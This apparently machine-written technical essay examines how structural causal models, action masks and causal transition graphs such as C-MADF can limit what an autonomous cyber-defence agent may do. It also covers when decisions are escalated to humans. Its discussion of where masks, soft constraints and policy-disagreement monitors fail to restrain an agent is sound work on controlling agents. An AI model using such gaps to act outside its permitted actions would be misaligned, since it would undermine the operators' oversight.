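# Causal Graphs as Limits on an Autonomous Agent's Actions: What Structural Causal Models Can and Cannot Guarantee

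## Causal models and agents that act: the background

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations specifying which variables in a system determine which others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework to work out what happens to a system when somebody changes part of it, a question that statistics alone cannot answer. Analysts have mostly used such models to explain past events. Some designers of autonomous agents now use them to derive limits on what an agent may do next.

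These designs come mainly from cyber defence, where waiting for a person can allow more damage. A response agent watches a network for signs of intrusion and can isolate a machine by cutting its connections, so that an intruder cannot take data out or move to other machines. Microsoft reported in August 2026 that its Defender software had isolated a compromised computer at the direct-selling company QNET 128 seconds after the first serious alert, with no action by QNET's staff. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to consider automating some containment while leaving incident handlers able to choose and carry out such actions by hand.

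But isolating a machine also cuts off any service it was providing. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) describe a constructed case in which an agent detects files being renamed in bulk on a critical server, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was an approved migration, so the only damage is the outage the agent causes. It is hard for software to tell an attack from legitimate work. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used a language model to sort alerts from a simulated network in which some benign activity resembled attacks. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks.

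Designers therefore look for limits that hold whatever the agent has learned. Many are plain rules that people have to write case by case. Microsoft's automatic isolation covers only workstations, expires after a time and lets operators release the machine sooner. For critical servers, such as those that look up network addresses, Microsoft offers a narrower containment that blocks the attacker while the server keeps running. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) may take only reversible actions on its own, and it first tries each one on a simulated copy of the network. A causal model offers a more general basis for a limit, because the structure of the system can explain why an action could or could not cause an outcome.

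### Equations and arrows

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the standard definition. An SCM has four parts:

- endogenous variables **V**, the quantities inside the model;
- exogenous or background variables **U**, whose values come from outside it;
- one equation for each endogenous variable, v = f(pa, u), which computes its value from its direct causes (its parents, pa) and its own background terms u;
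- a probability distribution P(**U**) over the background variables.

No variable may influence itself through a loop. The equations therefore determine every other variable once the values of the background variables are given, and all the uncertainty in the model comes from P(**U**).

The causal graph of an SCM has a node for each endogenous variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first is an input to the second's equation. A causal graph without loops is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, and a variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it along such a path. (Where two variables share a background term, Park and Lee draw a double-headed arrow between them.) The graph leaves out the form of the equations and all the probabilities, so many SCMs have the same graph.

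The example throughout is an agent that looks after one server and may isolate it. Each variable is 1 if the statement beside it is true and 0 if it is false.

| Variable | Statement | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Malware is on the server | M = U_M, which is 1 with probability 0.01 |
| J | A backup job is running | J = U_J, which is 1 with probability 0.10 |
| T | Outbound traffic is heavy | T = M or J |
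| I | The server is isolated | I = T |
| X | Data is lost | X = M and not I |
| O | There is an outage | O = I |

The two background terms are independent. Malware copying data out and a backup both produce heavy traffic, so the traffic alone does not distinguish them. The equation for I records how human operators acted in the past, when they isolated the server whenever they saw heavy traffic. The arrows run M → T, J → T, T → I, M → X, I → X and I → O, so the descendants of I are X and O.

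There are four possible cases: neither malware nor a backup is present (probability 0.891), only a backup is present (0.099), only malware is present (0.009), or both are present (0.001). Heavy traffic and isolation occur together in the last three cases, which have a total probability of 0.109.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose an analyst goes through the operators' logs and picks out the occasions on which they isolated the server. On what share of them was malware present? Malware always produced heavy traffic and heavy traffic always led to isolation, so every malware case is in the pile:

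P(M=1 | I=1) = 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 9.2%.

Now suppose that an agent isolates the server itself, without looking at the traffic. Pearl's notation for this is do(I=1), an intervention. To work out its effect, one replaces the equation I = T by I = 1, leaves every other equation and the background probabilities as they were, and computes the variables again in order. The arrow from T to I disappears, since traffic no longer has any say in whether the server is isolated. The equation for M is untouched, and so

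P(M=1 | do(I=1)) = 1%.

The 9.2% reflected the operators' habits. They isolated the server in response to heavy traffic, so the isolation was evidence of malware. If an agent isolates the server regardless of traffic, the isolation is no longer evidence of malware, and it does not cause malware either.

That last conclusion follows from the graph alone. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) states the general rule that an intervention propagates only through the descendants of the variable it sets. Setting I therefore cannot alter M, J or T, but it can alter X and O. Under do(I=0), the server loses data with probability 1% and never suffers an outage, while under do(I=1) it never loses data and always suffers an outage. An intervention need not change every descendant, though. Compared with the operators' old practice, do(I=1) raises the probability of an outage from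 10.9% to 100% but leaves the probability of data loss at zero.

The logs contain no data loss, even when the server stayed connected, because the operators left it connected only when traffic was light, and light traffic meant no malware. An analyst who used P(X=1 | I=0) = 0 as a forecast would conclude that isolation prevents no data loss and causes an outage every time. For an agent deciding to leave the server connected regardless of traffic, the correct probability of data loss is P(X=1 | do(I=0)) = 1%. Malware is a confounder because it affects both the action, through traffic, and the outcome, and it makes isolation look worse than it is.

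Confounding can even reverse the ranking of two actions. In an example from Park and Lee, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Age also affects recovery, and treatment 1 lowers a patient's chances by an amount η. If η is 0.1, the records show that nobody recovers on treatment 0 and 37.5% recover on treatment 1. But if every patient received the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. Treatment 1 therefore looks better in the records although it is worse, and collecting more of these records would not correct the ranking.

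### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Roughly, they concern what one sees, what would follow from doing something, and what would have happened had someone acted differently. For the server, the probability of data loss without isolation is different at each level, although the three questions look the same at first.

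| Level | Expression | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(X=1 \| I=0) | How often did the server lose data when operators left it connected? | 0 |
| Intervention | P(X=1 \| do(I=0)) | How likely is data loss if the agent keeps the server connected whatever the traffic? | 1% |
| Counterfactual | P(X=1 under I=0 \| I=1 in fact) | Operators isolated the server this morning. How likely is it that they would otherwise have lost data? | 9.2% |

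Computing the counterfactual takes three steps. First, we update the probabilities of the background terms given that the operators isolated the server, which raises the probability that U_M = 1 from 1% to 9.2%. Second, we replace the equation for I with I = 0. Third, we recompute X with the updated probabilities, which gives 9.2%.

A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used at the levels below it, but not necessarily at those above. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) also makes this point when setting out the hierarchy. Pearl argues that the first two levels are separate because an intervention changes the process that generated the data, so a record of the old process, however long, is not enough to predict what the new one will do. Operators could close this gap with an experiment, by isolating the server at random and counting the losses, but an experiment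 does not close the gap between the second and third levels, because nobody can rerun this morning with the server left connected.

The full set of equations is enough to answer questions at all three levels, but a real agent almost never has it. Its designers may have a causal graph, drawn up by experts or estimated from logs (how well logs can support such an estimate is a separate problem), and data on how the system behaved when someone else made the decisions.

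### Policies, permitted actions and masks

The intervention do(I=1) sets one variable once, but an agent acts repeatedly and observes before it acts. The usual mathematical setting for this is the Markov decision process. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) defines one by a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each step, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, a distribution over starting states and a maximum length. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the server agent, a state might record whether traffic is heavy, what evidence the agent has collected and whether the server is connected. The actions might be to wait, collect evidence, isolate the server and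 reconnect it, and the reward might penalize an outage and penalize lost data much more heavily.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, usually expressed as a probability for each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total discounted reward.

A policy is also an intervention. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat it as replacing the action's equation with a rule that takes inputs, whereas do(I=1) replaces the equation with a constant. For example, the rule "isolate when traffic is heavy, unless a backup is running" (I = T and not J) adds an arrow from J to I to the graph. Under this rule, outages fall to 0.9%, from 10.9% under the operators' rule, and data loss rises from zero to 0.1%, the probability that malware and a backup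 coincide.

The difference between seeing and doing also applies to the transition probabilities of the decision process. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose manager decides each day whether to restock. Unrecorded operating errors affect both that decision and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, an empty shop that did not restock is full the next day with probability 0.1. If an agent sets the decision to "do not restock" regardless of those errors, the probability is 0.82. An agent that planned with the recorded probability would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that an empty shop will be full the next day if it does not restock.

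So far, the agent could take any action in A in every state. The admissible action set A(s) is the subset of A that the agent may execute in state s. A designer could define this set by hand, for example by ruling out isolation while traffic is light. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) instead derive the set from a learned causal graph, in a design they call C-MADF.

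An action mask is the code that enforces A(s). A neural-network policy typically scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions each have a score of 1, so each has probability 0.25. If the third is inadmissible, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, virtually zero and 0.33. If the masked action is "isolate", the network's original score for it has no effect.

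The mask also changes training. The agent never samples the masked action in that state, and in the same illustration the update to the action's score is exactly zero, so the agent learns nothing about the action. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask to limit which units the agents could select. The agents averaged a return of 40 on every size of map, but their policy had learned little of the limit. When the experimenters removed the mask after training, the average return on the largest map fell to about 17, and the agents selected invalid units about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps.

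The common alternative is a penalty, which leaves the forbidden action available but subtracts reward whenever the agent takes it. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), training without a mask can lower an action's probability in states the agent has not yet visited, even though the action is valid there, because the network shares features across states. An agent that learned in this way not to isolate a quiet server might become less likely to isolate an infected one.

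According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), autonomous incident response still lacks formal safety guarantees under distribution shift and adversarial inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a model was built and those under which it is used, as when the company starts running backups every night and J equals 1 more often than the original tenth of the time. An adversarial input is data that an opponent has chosen or altered to change what the agent does. For example, an intruder might flood the server's outgoing connection with harmless traffic so that the agent isolates the server.

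## What makes an action admissible

Deriving the admissible action set A(s) from a causal model is difficult because the model has no notion of permission, or even of an agent. On paper, an analyst can intervene on every endogenous variable, and in typical causal inference, according to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), any intervention one can write down is well defined. In the server model, do(M=0) removes the malware and do(X=0) prevents data loss, but the agent has no command that does either. Nothing in the equations shows who can, may or should carry out an intervention.

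### Five senses of the word

"Admissible" can mean at least five things, and they depend on different kinds of information.

| Sense | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | Can this agent do it now? | Credentials, connections, time |
| Authorised | Do the owner's rules permit it? | Policies and approvals |
| Effective | Can it change the outcome? | The causal graph can rule this out |
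| Possibly optimal | Could it be the best choice? | The causal model and the goal |
| Safe | Does it keep the probability of a named harm below a set limit? | The equations, the probabilities and the limit |

Being able to take an action and being authorized to take it are separate conditions. An agent with administrator rights can isolate a payment server even if company policy reserves that decision for a person. Conversely, an agent may have full approval to isolate the server but be unable to do so because an intruder has cut its link to the firewall.

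An action can be executable and authorised and still achieve nothing, depending on the policy in force. Suppose the agent has decided to keep the server connected whatever the traffic, which fixes I at 0. Cancelling the backup, do(J=0), then changes only the traffic, because J can affect outages and data loss only through I. Under the operators' old rule, J did affect I, and cancelling backups would have cut outages from 10.9% to 1%.

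Isolating the server while traffic is light is certainly effective, since it causes an outage. But in this model light traffic means that there is no malware, so the outage prevents nothing. Isolation is never the best choice in that state, however much the company fears losing data. (Sometimes the graph alone, without the equations, is enough to show that a choice can never be best.)

Someone must name a harm and set a limit on it before an action can be called safe. Suppose the company accepts outages on at most 5% of occasions and data loss on at most 0.5%, and considers one data loss as bad as a thousand outages.

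| Rule | Outage | Data loss | Average cost, in outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always isolate | 100% | 0 | 1.000 |
| Never isolate | 0 | 1% | 10.000 |
| Isolate when traffic is heavy | 10.9% | 0 | 0.109 |
| The same, unless a backup is running | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.009 |

The third rule is the best by the company's own costs, costing about a tenth as much as the last one, but only the last rule stays within both of the company's safety limits.

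A mask that relies only on the graph's arrows enforces effectiveness, the third sense. It can remove pointless actions, but it lets through a disastrous isolation because disastrous actions also change the outcome.

### Adding the agent to the model

Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) address the first two senses in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*. They use the term "intervention–feasibility gap" for the mismatch between formal interventions and what an agent can carry out. Their simplest example has four yes-or-no variables: whether an alarm is shown, whether the response window is long enough, whether a human aborts, and whether a bad outcome occurs. The human aborts if there is an alarm and enough time. The bad outcome occurs unless the human aborts.

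In this case the alarm was shown, but the human had no time to abort, and the outcome was bad. Applying do(human aborts) deletes the equation for aborting and makes the human abort regardless, so the bad outcome disappears. The calculation is correct, but an investigator would be wrong to conclude that the human could have prevented the accident, because the deleted equation contained the time constraint. Chakraborty and colleagues would rather ask what made the window so short, such as the speed of the automation or the design of the warning.

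Their remedy, the Resource-Aware SCM, keeps the equations as they are and adds a description of what each agent can do:

- **Controlled variables.** Each agent has a set of endogenous variables that it can set directly. A primitive action assigns a value to one of them.
- **Observations.** A function gives what the agent can see of the current values.
- **Resources.** Each action has a cost, which the agent pays from its own store. Resources can be consumable, such as time or budget, or exclusive, such as a lock that two holders cannot share.
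- **Gate predicates.** Each action has a yes-or-no test of whether it is available, given the agent's observation, the resources and what has been done so far.

A trace is a sequence of these actions. Each step begins by computing every variable from the equations, determining what the acting agent observes, and evaluating the gate. If the gate is open, the agent incurs the cost and the assignment becomes permanent. An outcome is feasible for an agent if some executable trace consisting only of that agent's actions ends with the outcome true.

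Suppose that malware is copying data from the server, no backup is running, and the server stays connected unless the agent acts. The agent controls only I. Setting I to 1 uses one approval, and the gate opens if the agent sees heavy traffic and holds an approval. The agent has a one-step trace that prevents the data loss if it holds an approval, but no trace without one, even though do(I=1) still prevents the loss in the equations. Removing the malware with do(M=0) is never admissible, because the agent does not control M.

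The method also covers actions that need several parties. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a system under attack that pauses only if at least k of n signers approve. Setting "paused" to 1 prevents the loss in the model, but no signer controls that variable. When k is more than 1, no single signer can prevent the loss, but k signers can if the approval window is still open and each can pay for an approval.

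If every action on an agent's controlled variables requires no resources and every gate is open, the added layer makes no difference, so an outcome is feasible exactly when some ordinary intervention on those variables produces it. Adding members to a coalition provably never removes any of its options. The same is true of giving an agent more resources, as long as extra resources never close a gate.

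Some features of the framework are awkward for a response agent. It treats organisational rules as gates, so it does not distinguish what an agent cannot do from what it may not do. That is reasonable when judging whether a person could have acted otherwise, but the difference matters in security because an agent with administrator rights can break a rule unless some code enforces it. An action may also set each variable only once, so an agent that isolates a server and later reconnects it would need a separate copy of I for each moment. Finally, gates are meant to depend on what the agent can see, but their formal definition also includes the values of the background variables among their inputs. Those values, together with the actions already taken, determine everything in the model, so the designer has to write gates that ignore them.

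### Checking an action while the agent runs

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coalition has an executable trace of at most k steps that reaches a given outcome is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed trace in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It steps through the trace, solves the equations, tests each gate and confirms each payment. This assumes that the individual gates and equations are themselves quick to evaluate.

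The proof of hardness uses SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. The proof gives one agent a free, ungated switch for each variable and makes the goal true exactly when the switches satisfy the formula. The agent can then reach the goal if and only if the formula has a solution. A polynomial-time method for deciding feasibility would therefore also solve SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP, an open question.

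This suggests that a guard that checks actions at run time should leave the search for plans to the agent. Testing whether the next action's gate is open takes little computation, and so does checking a complete plan that the agent proposes. Finding out whether any plan exists can take a lot. Twenty two-valued controls, each left alone or set to 0 or 1, give about 3.5 billion final combinations, before counting the orders in which the agent could set them.

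Many safety claims are harder still to certify because they are claims that something cannot happen, such as that no permitted sequence of actions ends in an outage. A single trace that ends in an outage refutes such a claim, but there is no known way to give a short proof of every true one. The worst case may not arise in a small system, and the server agent has almost nothing to search because it has only one control. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest searching with existing SAT solvers and attaching a checkable trace to each claim that something is feasible.

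Even the check that takes little computation requires known values of the background variables, and a response agent that sees only heavy traffic does not know whether malware is present. The paper leaves probabilistic and knowledge-based versions of feasibility to future work.

### Constraints and lists of allowed interventions

Two older approaches restrict interventions without describing agents. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds a set of permitted states to the equations, because some variables are related by definition rather than by cause. For example, a standard SCM allows an intervention that sets total cholesterol and each kind of cholesterol to arbitrary values at once, which is impossible because the total is the sum of the kinds.

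A simple example is a model that contains a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. An equation sets the Celsius value to 35, a constraint ties the two scales together, and heatstroke occurs at 40 °C. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104, which is 40 °C, should cause heatstroke. But the Celsius equation still gives 35, which conflicts with the Fahrenheit value, so the model has no solution. A new operation, disconnect, fixes this by removing the Celsius equation. The constraint then sets Celsius to 40, and heatstroke occurs.

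Without the disconnection, the statement "after setting Fahrenheit to 104 there is no heatstroke" is true, because any claim about every solution is true when there are no solutions. A guard that approves an action whenever no solution of the model contains the harm would therefore approve every action for which the model has no solution. The guard must also check that a solution exists.

The server model has the same problem. A server that is cut off sends no heavy traffic, so a careful designer would exclude states with I = 1 and T = 1. But the equation T = M or J keeps T at 1 when malware is present, so the intervention do(I=1) then has no solution until the designer disconnects T.

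Constraints of this kind can exclude an impossible state, but they apply equally to every agent, whether or not it holds the firewall credentials.

The other approach is to list the allowed interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) makes such a list part of the model's definition. In one example, someone in a room with two light bulbs and a window cannot reach the switch and has no curtains to draw, but can remove the bulbs, so the list contains only turning off either bulb or both. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) also attaches a list of allowed interventions to a model, and suggests that it might contain the ones under our control.

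That sounds like the executable sense, but in this literature the list mainly serves to connect a detailed model with a coarser one. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups, whom a campaign tries to influence with two advertisements. The coarse model records only each group's total. Running an advertisement makes sense in both models, whereas changing the vote of voter 3 has no clear counterpart in the coarse one, so the list leaves it out. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives the general reason: some detailed interventions set only part of a coarse variable. An intervention can thus be "allowed" merely because it translates. (*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) even uses the word "admissible" for the interventions on such a list.)

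The list still matters for agents, because a coarse model may be right only for the interventions on that list. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their examples of exact agreement between detailed and coarse models would fail if the lists were longer. A company that gives its agent a new command may therefore invalidate a previously accurate model, even though the network has not changed.

A short list of allowed interventions also makes a wrong model harder to detect. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which one variable causes a second with a model in which the two are unrelated. If the causal model allows only interventions that set the first variable, and the other model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model counts as a faithful transformation of the other under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, even in a strengthened form. Beckers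 and Halpern tightened the definition partly for this reason.

### What "isolate the host" actually sets

So far we have assumed that the designer knows which intervention each command carries out. In practice, a command such as "isolate the host" may differ from do(I=1), the intervention that represents it in the model. Isolating a server also interrupts a backup to another machine, so the command changes J as well as I. But do(I=1) leaves J unchanged, because J is not a descendant of I. The designer can define J as the backup's state before the decision, but then the model has no variable for a failed backup.

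Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an invented example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. A medium total cholesterol can mean high LDL with low HDL, or the reverse. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and their figures imply about 0.48 for the whole population. Setting total cholesterol to medium may therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the mix of LDL and HDL, so they call the manipulation ambiguous.

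One can report both figures, weight them by how likely each way of reaching the total is, or answer "can't tell". Giving a single figure without a warning is misleading, and a randomised trial would produce such a figure. It would measure the effect of whichever drug or diet the experimenters used, and they could not tell from the results that another drug could have the opposite effect.

"Isolated" can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the logs record I = 1 whenever an operator blocked the server's outgoing connections, cut off its users, or did both. Suppose also that data loss depends only on whether the connections were blocked, and an outage only on whether users were cut off.

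| What the command does | Data loss | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks outgoing connections | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts off users | 1% | 100% |
| Does both | 0 | 100% |

The original equations describe only the last row. An agent whose command works as in the first row would avoid isolating servers to prevent an outage that would never happen. An agent whose command works as in the second row would cause the outage and still lose the data.

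The obvious reply is to use a finer model that replaces I with separate variables for outgoing connections and for users. Each command then becomes a different intervention with a definite effect. The designer can also choose the option in the first row, which the coarse model could not represent. Beckers and colleagues do something similar with their disconnect operation, since stating which equations to remove amounts to stating how the agent carries out the change.

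The finer model requires estimates of the separate effects, though. The old logs record only I, so somebody has to run new trials or rely on an expert to get them. Each additional control also enlarges the set of actions to authorise and search. There is no natural point at which to stop refining the actions, either. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that even "perform cataract surgery" covers different surgeons, places, times and equipment.

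The designer can reasonably stop drawing distinctions once the remaining differences no longer affect the outcome in question. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, both ways of reaching a medium cholesterol total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the total is enough to predict heart disease, but not another disease that HDL alone causes. The designer therefore has to repeat the test for every harm the agent is supposed to avoid.

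Ambiguity also weakens conclusions that an action has no effect on an outcome, which a designer would use to pass the action as harmless. Spirtes and Scheines list what an analyst could infer from data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases. In their first example, allowing for ambiguous manipulations changes four conclusions from "no effect" to "can't tell".

At any level of detail, someone still has to decide which commands count as which interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a dialogue in which Sofia predicts the result of do(B=5) and Omar tries it. When his result disagrees with her prediction, she says he must have changed A as well, and she accepts the experiment only once the result matches. By that standard, no experiment can count against a model that fits the passive observations.

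The standard is harder to avoid than it looks. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four plausible requirements together lead to it, at least for actions that change the data:

- An action that produces the same distribution as a modelled intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which others are in the model.
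- An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

To make a model testable, its designer has to give up at least one of these. For the server, the team could specify in advance that a particular firewall command counts as blocking outgoing connections, whatever happens next. If data leaves the server after the agent issues that command, the team has to correct the model rather than dismiss the leak as a failed isolation.

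## From a causal graph to permitted transitions

Once a team has settled what each command does, it still has to decide when the agent may issue it. In C-MADF, Zhang and colleagues make this depend on how far an investigation has got. The agent may isolate a machine only from certain stages, and it has to pass through other stages first. The design has five parts:

1. An algorithm estimates a causal graph from past telemetry, the stream of logs, network flows and other measurements that machines produce. It gives each arrow a confidence score.
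2. A second algorithm combines the causal graph with an ontology, a hand-written description of the stages of an investigation, and produces a transition graph.
3. An action mask removes every action that does not follow an arrow out of the current stage. There are 18 actions in all, such as collecting evidence, isolating a host and blocking a network flow.
4. Two policies with opposed rewards each propose one of the remaining actions.
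5. A person takes over the decision if the two policies disagree too much, or if a score for the quality of the explanation is too low.

### How the algorithm adds an arrow

The algorithm that builds the transition graph first takes the list of stages from the ontology. To each stage s it attaches a set V(s) of measured variables that the agent needs in order to justify being at that stage. It then starts with no arrows and goes through every ordered pair of stages:

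```
for each ordered pair of stages (s1, s2):
    if the ontology counts s2 as a valid progression from s1:
        if all required causal parents of V(s2) are satisfied:
            add the arrow s1 → s2
            define an action for that arrow
```

Finally, the new actions become the action set A. The designers use past incidents or benchmark data to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each stage, and write a reward that weighs successful mitigation and useful evidence against disruption and cost.

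The algorithm takes the SCM's equations as input but never uses them. The second test uses only the arrows of the causal graph, so the algorithm never computes what isolating a machine would do. The transition probabilities do not come from the SCM either, and the operators' habits can confound estimates of them from old incidents.

The algorithm also defines one action per arrow, whereas a real agent issues commands. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing the actions as a separate modelling task, because defenders normally work through command lines and graphical tools that offer no ready-made list. Somebody therefore has to decide, for example, that "isolate host" is the action for the arrow from evidence to containment.

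Zhang and colleagues do not define "satisfied". The more workable reading is that the agent will already have measured the parents by the time it moves to the next stage. The word could also mean that the parents have values that support the next stage, for example that a scan has found malware, but the system builds the transition graph offline, before any incident, when there are no values to check.

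### Four stages for the server

The server agent's investigation can have four stages: alert, evidence, containment and resolved. At the alert stage, the agent has seen heavy traffic (T). Because it controls the firewall, it also knows whether the server is isolated (I). At the evidence stage, it scans for malware (M) and looks up the backup schedule (J).

The designer also has to choose the variables that justify each stage. Let containment require T, since heavy traffic is the reason for isolating the server. The causal parents of T are M and J, so the agent must first have measured both possible causes of the traffic. Let the resolved stage require X and O, data loss and outage, whose parents are M and I. The evidence stage requires M and J, which have no parents in the model. If the ontology accepts any forward move, however many stages it skips, the causal test gives these results:

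| Move | Parents the agent must have measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert → evidence | None | Permitted |
| Alert → containment | M and J | Blocked |
| Alert → resolved | M and I | Blocked |
| Evidence → containment | M and J | Permitted |
| Evidence → resolved | M and I | Permitted |
| Containment → resolved | M and I | Permitted |

The blocked move from alert to containment is what the human operators used to do. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their own graph with a similar blocked jump, from the initial alert straight to "threat mitigated".

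The arrow from evidence to resolved is just as important, because about 91% of heavy-traffic alerts in this model come from a backup alone. Without that arrow, the agent would have to isolate the server before it could close a false alarm.

The mask still allows a bad decision. Once the agent reaches the evidence stage, it can isolate the server whatever the scan found, because the permitted moves depend on the stage and not on the results. The transition graph ensures that the agent gathers evidence before it acts, but only the policy can make it use that evidence to choose an action.

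### Dependence and permission

The arrows in the two graphs mean different things, although the graphs look alike and are both acyclic in this example. In the causal graph, M → T means that traffic depends on malware, while in the transition graph, alert → evidence means that the agent may move from the alert stage to the evidence stage. The order can also be reversed. Malware comes before traffic in the causal graph, but the agent sees the traffic first and then looks for the malware.

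The two kinds of arrow can also be wrong in different ways. If malware on this server never produced heavy traffic, M → T would be a factual error that new data could expose. An arrow from alert to containment might be a bad rule, but telemetry could not show it to be false. When they introduce the transition graph, Zhang and colleagues explain this distinction, but they drop it in their formal analysis, where they define investigation stages as nodes of a "true causal DAG". Their bound on how often the agent makes an invalid move relies on that definition.

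Much of the restriction comes from the ontology. In the server example, the four stages allow twelve possible moves. The ontology rules out the six backward ones, and the causal test rules out two more, leaving four. A designer who wrote "collect evidence before containing or closing anything" into the ontology would get the same four moves without the causal test.

Even those two rejections depend on the designer's choice of variables. Suppose the designer had attached I to containment, reasoning that containment means isolating the server. The only causal parent of I is T, which the agent has already measured at the alert stage, so the algorithm would permit the jump. The arrow T → I only reflects the operators' old rule, so with a causal graph learned from their logs, the algorithm would permit the habit that the designer wanted to stop.

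Without an ontology, an SCM need not forbid anything. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) translate an SCM directly into a transition system to study which groups of agents could have prevented an outcome. They mark some variables as belonging to agents, and each transition sets one or more of these variables. The causal graph fixes who acts first, but each agent can still choose any value of its variable. In their example, a car has an obstacle ahead of it. A driver and an obstacle detector act first, which gives four combinations, and a driving assistant then either brakes or drives on, which gives eight. The assistant may drive on in all four cases. The same translation would always leave the server agent free to isolate or not.

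Conversely, designers can impose this kind of order without an SCM. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes each tool of a language-model agent by the facts it requires and the facts it produces. For example, to move a dentist's appointment, the agent needs an event identifier, which only the search tool produces. A filter finds a shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal and shows the agent only the next tool in it. In tests with 100 tools and simulated outputs, this cut the text the models processed by about 90% compared with showing every tool. Babu and Iyer call the method causal only in an operational sense. A similar rule requiring a scan result before isolation would block the server agent's jump.

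*Contract2Tool* (2026) traces such contracts to STRIPS and PDDL, two older formalisms for automated planning, and notes that designers usually have to write them by hand. It proposes a way to learn them from evidence about how tools behave.

The causal graph can reveal an omission in the ontology, as it did with the permissive one above, and it can change the rules when the network changes. If the company introduces a nightly software update that produces heavy traffic, the next estimate of the causal graph should give T a third parent. Containment will then require the agent to check for an update as well, even though nobody wrote a rule about updates.

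But if no earlier stage measures that third variable, the arrow from evidence to containment disappears and the agent can no longer isolate an infected server. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying each new causal graph on recent data and adopting it only if the set of permitted moves stays stable enough. They also acknowledge that a predefined ontology limits how well the system can adapt to unforeseen attacks, and suggest letting analysts review and add new patterns after novel incidents.

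The experiments do not separate the effect of the causal test from that of the hand-written stages. A variant that removes the causal model and relies only on agreement between the policies does much worse, but no variant keeps the stages and drops only the causal test.

### Soft limits and escalation

C-MADF has both hard and soft limits. Each transition has a confidence score between 0 and 1 from the causal discovery step. Zhang and colleagues treat transitions above a threshold as hard constraints and those below it as soft. The system does not rule out soft transitions, but it monitors them more closely and may call in a person. The construction algorithm has no such threshold and gives no score to an arrow it leaves out, so an implementer has to decide how to combine the algorithm with the hard/soft distinction. If the data only weakly supported M → T and J → T, the ban on isolating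 the server at the alert stage might become only a warning, so anyone who wants to rely on the ban has to check whether it is hard or soft.

Two policies choose among the actions the mask permits. The Blue-Team policy earns a large reward for stopping a threat after gathering the required evidence, and is penalized for unnecessary disruption. The Red-Team policy earns a large reward for opposing unjustified disruption and a small one for a well-supported mitigation; despite its name, it does not play the attacker. The two policies have the same network design but are trained separately, so any difference in their choices should come from their rewards.

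One way to measure the disagreement between the Blue-Team and Red-Team policies is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Suppose that at the evidence stage the Blue-Team policy isolates the server with probability 0.9 and closes the case with probability 0.1, while the Red-Team policy assigns these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The distance is 0.7, and if this exceeds the threshold, a person decides.

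This measure cannot detect disagreement at the alert stage. The mask leaves only one action, collecting evidence, so both policies must give it probability 1 and the distance is zero however different their training was. The more tightly the mask restricts the agent, the less disagreement the measure can detect. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that compares the policies' estimates of each action's value, which could still differ. They warn that two policies with the same blind spot may make the same mistake, and propose using a different kind of model for each policy.

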